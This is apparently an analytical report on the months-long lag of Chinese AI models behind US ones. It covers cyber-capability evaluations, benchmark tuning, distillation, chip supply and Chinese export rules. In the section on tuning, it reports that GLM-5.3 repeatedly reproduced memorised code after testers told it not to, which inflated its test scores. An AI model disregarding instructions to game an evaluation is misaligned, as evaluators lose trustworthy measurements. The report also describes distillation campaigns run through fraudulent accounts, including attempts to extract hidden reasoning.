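The first three rows show near parity, but models already score close to the maximum on those tests, which leaves little room for a gap. The three widest gaps are on tests that require long sequences of actions, two in hacking and one in ordinary programming.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. In cyber, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of only about four months. GLM-5.2 was therefore less far behind in cyber than it was overall, even though its cyber scores look poor beside those of Mythos Preview.

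This also allows a rough estimate of K3's lag in cyber. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both joint cyber tests but scored lower on ExploitBench than GPT-5.5 had in CAISI's earlier run. If K3 lies between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in cyber, its lag was three to five months, no longer than its five-month lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

UK AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten in 2025. The two ends of that range come from different kinds of task. On short tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched models that were four months old. On the 32-step network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the same pattern. It was five months behind on short tasks, but did worse on the network attack than a seven-month-old model that had never been at the frontier.

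The institute cautioned that the network result rests on fewer tests, and that a model may stall because it lacks a hacking skill or because it fails to follow a long plan. The institute also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It gave each model the same number of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, rather than the same budget. One network run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

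### Evaluations since August 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's result, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

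GLM-5.3 can look close to the frontier or far from it, depending on which American model it is compared with. In tests described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. It succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The same article reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. Mythos Preview dates from April and GPT-6 Astra from September, so GLM-5.3 could have nearly caught up with the first and still be far behind the second.

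Estimates of the lag in months vary less. AsiaOne reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading US systems in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index and found a longer lag.

Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested it on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, which represented the frontier of closed models in June 2026, though neither model completed the hardest network. The institute concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

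A Chinese model can look like an equal on general tests for a few weeks if it arrives shortly before the next round of American releases. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and two other leading American models at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

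The table puts these results on a common scale:

| Test | Chinese model | US model at a similar level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text votes | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | US trend | 5 |
| CAISI, all domains | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 |
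| Joint UK–US cyber tests | Kimi K3 | between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 | 3–5 |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.3 | not named | 4 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | not named | 6–7 |
| UK AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 |

The Arena result implies as long a lag as K3's hacking result, even though the first seemed to show parity and the second a wide gap. This leaves the smaller question of why Chinese models do worse on long tasks and some private tests, and why they score lower in outside evaluations than in their developers' own.

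### Tuning to public benchmarks

If Chinese labs tune their models to well-known tests more than American labs do, those models should fall further behind on private or new tests in every domain, including harmless ones. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with these labs, wrote that K3's brittleness "smells to me" like this kind of tuning.

GLM-5.2's results give some support to the idea that Chinese labs tune their models to public tests. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private PortBench. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public SWE-Bench Verified and five times GLM-5.2's on PortBench. Comparing odds allows for the different difficulty of the two software tests. But Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, and if Z.ai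 had tuned GLM-5.2 to the public one, that lead should be larger on PortBench.

AsiaOne reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproducing computer code from memory after testers had told it not to, which let it reach correct answers without working them out. Memorised code inflates scores on tests that draw on public software, whether or not the developer intended it.

Developers also choose the test conditions for the scores they publish at launch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives K3.1 Pro 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot took its competitors' scores from a mix of leaderboards, company documents and its own runs, so the comparisons across its benchmarks are not like for like.

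Tuning therefore probably explains part of the difference between launch claims and outside evaluations. It can't explain K3's poor result on ExploitBench, because that benchmark is public and Moonshot could have tuned for it. It also doesn't explain K3.1 Pro's result on the new networks, which Moonshot could hardly have trained for.

### Distillation from models that refuse dangerous tasks

The Decoder suggests distillation as another cause of K3's profile. In distillation, a lab sends many requests to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic's safety classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a lab that distilled Claude would collect plenty of examples of programming and general knowledge but few of working attacks. Its model should then be strong in most subjects but weak in those where Claude's answers are blocked. The White House science adviser, Michael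 Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable.

K3 fits this prediction, and so does an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. When CAISI tested K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93% on one mathematics test, compared with 92% for GPT-5. On Cybench, a hacking test, it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%. It was only seven points behind GPT-5 in ordinary software engineering.

Other models don't fit this explanation well. GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than overall, the reverse of the prediction. Both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro also did very poorly on PortBench, a harmless programming task that no American model would have reason to refuse. GLM-5.3 then doubled GLM-5.2's exploit score with the same underlying model. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai attributes all the gains to synthetic training environments and more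 reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A lab can evidently improve a model's hacking ability through such practice, without copying the answers that American models refuse to give.

In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the idea that Chinese progress depends on distillation, since it improved after American labs had tightened their defences. This argument is weak because Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) instead attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Even if the committee is right in general, refusals explain at most part of the uneven results, and mainly Moonshot's.

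### Removing abilities before release

If a developer removes an ability before release, it should have an internal version that is stronger mainly in that ability. An outside tester who sees only the released model can't easily distinguish deliberate removal from distillation, because both produce a model that is good at most things and bad at hacking.

According to Maier, Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro's hacking ability rose steadily with more training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open-weight release but kept the general coding tasks. On an internal test of attacks on recently disclosed flaws, the released version solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material and tasks included.

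This is evidence of withholding, because Moonshot had a more capable version and chose to release a weaker one. Tuning and distillation, by contrast, are evidence of a real lag. A lab that has tuned its model to public tests has no better model in house, and it is further behind than its scores suggest. If a lab couldn't copy hacking skills from Claude, its internal models lack those skills too, so its cyber lag is real.

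Moonshot withheld only a small amount. The removal cut the odds of success on an internal hacking test from about 9.5 to one to 4.3 to one, a factor of 2.2. On CAISI's scale, that would be about 140 points, or two and a half months of progress at the rate its data show across all domains. This conversion is crude because it applies a general rate to a hacking test, and hacking ability has recently risen faster than that rate.

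Removal is also a poor explanation for K3's weak result in July. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, and even after the removal it is substantially better at hacking than K3. The simplest explanation is that Moonshot had not yet trained K3 enough.

Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This policy has had little effect so far, because K3.1 Pro was four to five months behind anyway, but it could matter more later. If Moonshot caught up but kept its open models three months behind in cyber, testers would report a lag that no longer existed inside the company. Tests of MiniMax M4 may already have this problem, if MiniMax did reduce the public version's hacking ability. But removing hacking skills can't explain why Chinese models trail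 by months on Arena, PortBench and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measure work that nobody has a safety reason to suppress.

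## Would a shortage of chips explain the lag without any withholding?

A shortage of chips would explain the lag without any withholding. The US has between 9 and 33 times as much computing power as China, depending on the measure. A simple calculation based on that advantage gives a lag of 10 to 16 months, but the measured gap between releases is only five to eight months. Chinese labs are probably closer than the calculation suggests because of a mixture of distillation and efficient training. The shortage doesn't rule out hidden models, because the largest Chinese companies could afford a big training run and keep quiet about it.

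### How Chinese labs get their chips

Labs train large models on thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months. Nvidia, a US company, designs the best of these chips, and US export controls restrict their sale to China. Chinese labs make do with domestic chips, smuggled chips and chips in foreign data centres.

Huawei makes the leading domestic alternative to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has argued that Huawei's latest systems can replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, although it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. A lab can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, but only if Huawei can produce enough. Liang sees production capacity as a remaining constraint, as Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance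 of Open-Weight Models*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute.

Epoch AI doesn't expect China to close the gap this decade, even if Huawei keeps to its roadmap and Chinese memory makers meet their expansion targets. Nvidia's chips use denser manufacturing processes that Huawei can't get. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

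Chinese chips are good enough to train large models, as Meituan showed with LongCat 2.0. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Z.ai has switched on part of its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. The shortage limits the size and number of a lab's training runs.

tilmanr and Schaeffer count smuggled chips among the capabilities that China derives from the United States. Smugglers don't publish figures, so any national total for China could be too low.

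Until November 2026, Chinese labs could also rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing any. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that such chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times finding that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia.

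A US rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to end this. Suppliers now need a licence to provide US chips to a foreign data centre that gives customers from China and other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s.

Moonshot depends on rented chips more than most labs. It recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). People familiar with the company told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad. In that case, Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027. The new rule came too late to have caused the lag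 measured during 2026, but Moonshot's difficulties show that it relied heavily on foreign chips.

### How large is the deficit?

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave the most direct estimate. In Cheung and Wang's account, he told investors that China has only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which puts it two years behind. The "roughly two years" in the Jamestown article comes from this remark. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in May 2026, and a purported transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with the investors later circulated on the Chinese internet, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*.

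Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports that Liang puts the lag at six to 18 months and also attributes it mainly to limited computing power. The two-year estimate may refer to the shortage of computing power and the shorter one to the lag in models, which would make them compatible.

Other estimates point the same way:

- The United States has 74% of the world's computing power, according to a White House report cited by Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. If Liang's 5% is right, China has about 4%.
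- The four largest US technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, and their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion, Cheung and Wang report. That is a ratio of about nine to one.
- Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute last year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

The ratio of US to Chinese spending is smaller than Liang's estimate of the ratio for computing power. The difference is plausible if Chinese companies get less computing power for their money, as they would if they paid extra for scarce Nvidia chips or bought weaker domestic ones.

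Liang was raising money for a company that needs chips, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. But other Chinese AI leaders have made similar statements. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said at a summit in January that the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed at all. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, called computing power China's most significant disadvantage, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Speakers at the same summit put the chance of Chinese companies overtaking labs such as OpenAI within three to five years at less than 20%.

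These statements are also evidence that Chinese labs haven't secretly caught up. If DeepSeek had a secret model as good as the best American ones, Liang would have had good reason to mention it to people about to invest billions of yuan. Instead he apparently told them that China was well behind. A state secrecy order could have stopped him from mentioning the model, but it wouldn't have required him to volunteer such a discouraging estimate.

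### What a large training run needs

Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that Chinese draft rules also use as a threshold. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A lab could complete the run in 100 days with about 29,000 chips, or in 200 days with half as many. The table applies the same assumptions to two real models, using Luong's estimates of their training compute. Digital Citizen reports that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 H100s at the time of Liang's investor call, so the last column shows how long training would have taken using all of it.

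| Training run | FLOP | Chip-days (millions) | Time on 750 H100s | Time on 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.43 | 1.6 years | 22 days |
| Worked example | 10²⁶ | 2.9 | 11 years | 145 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 14.5 | 53 years | 2 years |

DeepSeek could have trained a model on the scale of Qwen3-Max in about three weeks, but a run the size of Grok 4's would have occupied all its chips for two years. DeepSeek had added much of its capacity in the two months before the call, so it probably had less capacity when it trained V4, which was released in late April.

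The new US rule matters so much to labs that rent because a lab that stayed just below the threshold would need 39 data centres to assemble 29,000 H100s (see the 750-chip column). Chips train a model much less efficiently when spread over many distant sites.

Scarce chips slow research as well as the final training run. Before a lab spends months training a large model, it tests new methods on smaller ones, and many of the methods fail. Suppose each test uses 1% of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, or 29,000 chip-days. With 20,000 chips and no other work, a lab could complete about 60 tests in three months. A lab with 20 times as many chips could complete more than 1,200, or run fewer tests on larger models, whose results are a better guide to what will work at full scale. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that much of the improvement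 in models comes from such repeated trials.

Serving users also takes chips, so a lab that is short of them may have to delay the public release of a finished model. Outsiders could mistake that delay for deliberate withholding. A lab can avoid part of this problem by publishing the weights, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips.

### From a shortage of chips to a lag in months

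Liang's two figures, 5% and two years, are consistent if computing power grows about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, China's computing power would grow about 20-fold (4.5 × 4.5) in two years, enough to go from 5% of the present US level to all of it.

This overstates the lag in models because training methods also improve. Suppose that each year labs learn to get the same result with a third of the compute. A Chinese lab that reaches a given level a year after a US lab then needs only a third as much compute for it. If both countries' computing power grows at the same rate and both have access to the same methods, the lag in years is:

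T = ln R / ln (G × A)

R is the US advantage in compute, G is the yearly growth in compute (4.5) and A is the yearly gain from better methods (3). The table gives the result for three measures of the US advantage.

| Measure of the US advantage | Ratio | Lag from compute alone (months) | Lag with better methods (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending by the largest technology companies, 2025 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
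| National computing power, according to Liang | 20 | 24 | 14 |
| Training compute of Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max | 33 | 28 | 16 |

The growth rates are assumptions, and faster progress would shorten the lag. If methods improved tenfold a year, Liang's ratio would give a lag of about nine months instead of 14. The number of smuggled chips is also uncertain, but even if China had twice as much computing power as Liang believes, the lag would fall only to 11 months.

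Even the shortest lag in the last column is longer than the measured release gap, which is most likely about six months. A chip shortage of this size could therefore explain the whole gap without any withholding. To be only six months behind with a twentieth of the compute, Chinese labs would have to get about five times as much out of each operation as this simple model allows, or about two and a half times as much with a ninth of the compute.

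### Distillation from American models

Distillation is one way to make up the difference. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop reported that they called these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

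China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance, Osmonbekov reports.

Most public figures on the scale of distillation come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from a US think tank, collects these figures but stresses that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic said Alibaba-affiliated operators used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026, about 640,000 a day. According to Constantin, Anthropic had linked at least another 23 million exchanges to Moonshot by September.

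The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained from them, because a lab can buy an expensive answer once and train on it repeatedly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes this reuse, drawing on a Reuters review in November of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further.

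Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. SCSP points out that benchmark scores can't settle the question because they don't separate a lab's own progress from its gains through distillation.

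The best estimate comes from DeepSeek researchers who, according to The News International, judged internally in October that they were roughly three to six months behind the top US models, and that the lag could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. The newspaper gives no source for the estimate. Ahmed's warning in late November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months appears to be based on it. If the account is right, nine months is a forecast of the lag without distillation, and the labs aren't that far behind now. Distillation would then be shortening DeepSeek's lag by about three to six months.

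Without distillation, the present release gap of about six months would grow to between nine and 12 months, which is close to the low end of the lag calculated from the chip shortage.

### Why distillation tends to leave a lab behind

A Chinese lab can't distil a US model until it has access to it. It then needs time to collect the model's answers, train on them and test the result, while the US lab works on its next model. If US labs hold a model for two months before release and a Chinese lab needs two more to learn from it, the Chinese lab is at least four months behind in any ability it gets this way.

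Chinese labs can respond quickly to new US models. SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. According to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), summarising a report by The Information, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and by late October DeepSeek and Moonshot had both released models that benefited from its outputs. UK AISI found that one of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was still only comparable in hacking to Mythos 5, a model from June.

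The stronger model's answers also show only part of what it can do. A lab sees the text the model produces but not its weights, and usually not its full reasoning. Constantin reports that OpenAI said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract that hidden reasoning. The weaker model learns mainly how to handle the kinds of request the lab thought to send, and it may be too small to reproduce everything in the answers. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced ones.

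A lab can still overtake the model it learned from by combining answers from several models, or by continuing with reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the result. But it then has to run its own experiments and needs many more chips, which Chinese labs lack.

The labs' behaviour in the autumn of 2026 is further evidence that they are not holding back much stronger models. As OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation, Moonshot began to distil models from Google and Meta, according to Reuters' sources. A lab with a secret model close to the US frontier could have distilled that model instead, without using fraudulent accounts or risking sanctions. Partly because of the same defences, Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. It instead released GLM-5.4, which it had built on an existing model with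 750 billion parameters. If Z.ai had been holding back a finished flagship, this would have been a good time to release it, unless the government had forbidden it to.

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Z.ai's delay gives his argument some support, although the report of the delay relies on anonymous sources and covers only one model.

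### Do efficiency gains offset the shortage?

Chinese labs have also learned to do more with fewer operations. For example, they have reduced the number of comparisons in attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of a text, or token, to the others. Basic attention compares every token with every other token, so a text ten times as long needs 100 times as many comparisons. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about ten billion. If the model first picks out the 2,000 most relevant tokens for each one, it needs only about 200 million, plus the computation to pick them.

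Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had cut the complexity of these calculations about tenfold. He thinks they found such methods because they had less compute, while US labs initially just used more of it. Z.ai similarly says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

These gains are real but smaller than they sound, because attention accounts for only part of the compute used to train a model. A tenfold cut in attention's compute therefore reduces the total by less than tenfold. Osmonbekov also cites Ameya Kanitkar of the measurement company Larridin, who found that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. That cost is the price of using a finished model, and it doesn't show how much compute the labs needed for training. The remaining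 25% probably includes the hardest tasks, where Kanitkar says US models keep their advantage.

It is also doubtful whether Chinese labs are more efficient than American ones. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued that neither DeepSeek nor Kimi K2 was strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in computational efficiency. Just Security concluded from the American labs' disclosures in early 2026 that China's apparent gains did not come from engineering alone. A lab that trains on the answers of a rival's model will look efficient because its compute figures leave out the compute the rival used to build that model. When Chinese labs publish their methods, American labs can apply them with far more chips.

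Efficiency therefore reduces the lag but probably can't eliminate it. It also makes training compute a less reliable guide to what a Chinese lab might have in house, since a very efficient lab could train a strong model with much less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Could a Chinese company train a frontier model unnoticed?

The largest Chinese companies could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. In late November, an Nvidia B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times. If a B300 does at least as much work as a B200, then by the new US rule's conversion rate between chips, the run would cost no more than about $220 million. The big Chinese technology companies spent a combined total of up to $40 billion on AI in 2025, so one such run would have taken less than 1% of that.

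A secret run of this size would be harder for the smaller labs. Moonshot rents its chips, so data-centre owners know how many it uses, and anyone who supplies it with a large number of US chips now has to apply for a licence. MiniMax and Z.ai had small budgets in 2025, and such a run would have left them little money for their public models. With the chips it had in May, DeepSeek would have had to stop nearly all its other work for five months, though it has since been expanding faster.

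Alibaba and ByteDance are the most plausible candidates for a secret project, since they are rich enough to run one alongside their public projects. The arrangement in Johor shows that Alibaba could use Nvidia chips through another company, at least until journalists found out. A training run on Huawei chips inside China would be even harder for foreigners to detect. Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's latest, so the run would need about 51,000 Huawei chips for 100 days. Huawei would know about such an order, and the Chinese government probably would too, but neither would have to disclose it.

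A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would not necessarily produce a model at the US frontier. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took five times as much compute. To match that in 100 days, a Chinese company would need about 145,000 H100s, or about 255,000 Huawei chips, unless it had found much more efficient methods. The largest companies could easily train a secret model somewhat better than the public ones, but to match the best American models in secret, they would need either a breakthrough in efficiency or a large share of the country's scarce chips, which they also need for their customers and their next releases.

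## What has the Chinese government restricted?

The Chinese government has begun to supervise transfers of advanced AI models abroad and has drafted rules that would require an export licence for many of them. Neither measure stops a company from offering a model over the internet to users in China or elsewhere. Outside testers can score any model they can reach this way, so the measures have probably added little to the release gap measured in 2026. Officials have discussed tighter limits, but there is no public evidence that they have ordered a company to withhold a finished model from all users.

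### The talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

In June and early July 2026, Chinese officials met leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including some not yet released. Reuters learned of the meetings from three people familiar with them, and The Straits Times published its report as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and the state planning agency took part.

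Two of the sources said the limits under discussion covered closed models as well as open ones. One said officials also discussed treating any leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. The scope was unsettled. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

The mention of unreleased models is the closest thing to public evidence that the state is withholding models, but it is weak. Every lab is preparing its next model, and a government that wants to control exports has to consider future models because it can't recall weights already published. In August, for example, 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* reported that ByteDance was developing a model with several trillion parameters, but that doesn't show that the state is withholding a finished model. (The article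 also attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI, so its details need some caution.) The talks also concerned access from overseas, and users in China would still notice how good a model was if people abroad couldn't use it.

Chinese officials had at least two reasons to want more control. According to Reuters' sources, officials were deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), a note from the Chinese policy research firm Trivium China, argued that Beijing also wanted a power similar to that of the US government, which was already working with American labs to control who could use such models.

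The other reason was the loss of technology through company sales. Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta agreed in December to buy it for at least $2 billion. China's state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. 荣 (2026) writes in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that this case played an important part in shaping the export rules that followed. Such a sale moves know-how and staff out of China, and a government can try to prevent that without withholding any model from the public.

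### The three-tier proposal

Reuters could not learn how the limits would work, but it found some hints in a roundtable on open-source AI that the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court had convened in May. There, as Cheung and Wang recount, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control:

- Basic and general-purpose technology: developers could open-source it after filing with regulators.
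- Strategic and frontier technology: developers would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology that bears on national security: developers would in principle not open-source it at all, or would open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

Reuters, working from a summary in an official court journal, gave a stricter version of the top tier, in which the most sensitive frontier models would be "barred from public release or restricted to domestic use". The difference matters for measuring the lag because outsiders can still test a model whose weights are closed, but not one that its developer is barred from releasing at all. Cheung and Wang's wording is probably closer to Chen's meaning, since the roundtable was about open-source technology.

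Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. A broad reading of the second test would include most strong coding models.

None of this was law. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* noted that there was no published regulation, only reported meetings and one unofficial proposal. But tiered control had official sympathy. By late July, according to Cheung and Wang, the state broadcaster CCTV's social media account Yuyuan Tantian was explaining it to a general audience.

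### Xi Jinping's speech

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that Beijing had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that others read too much into one line from Xi favouring openness. That line came from the first of four views Xi presented on AI development. The second called for stronger risk awareness and secure, controllable AI, and he closed by urging better measures against loss of control. Webster also traces the phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed, which used it to mean sharing technology in general.

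Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and China's main regulation on generative AI gives them equal emphasis. Webster therefore thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two. The events around the speech fit that interpretation better than they fit a firm commitment to openness. Reuters had reported ten days before the speech that officials were discussing limits on the best models, and Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after it without any visible obstacle.

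### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). It contains a draft that has no legal force yet and a registration duty that took effect the same day.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, but they may export restricted ones with a licence, as Chinese analysts stressed in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The public had until 15 November to comment.

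The registration duty fills the time until the final catalogue takes effect. Before exporting any technology on the draft list, a company must enter the deal in the commerce ministry's online system. Exports already under way count too. The duty applies in four situations:

- The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property.
- It licenses technology from China for use abroad.
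- The technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign party.
- The ministry specifically demands registration.

In each entry, the company gives its name, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The company decides for itself whether a deal requires an entry. The announcement doesn't describe officials approving or refusing entries, so the ministry gets information but no explicit veto.

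In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said the plan's main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Using a model through an API, website or app moves no weights abroad, so the export rules don't apply. They do apply when a company installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad. If the company installs it on its own overseas cloud, where it keeps more control, the draft allows an automatic licence.

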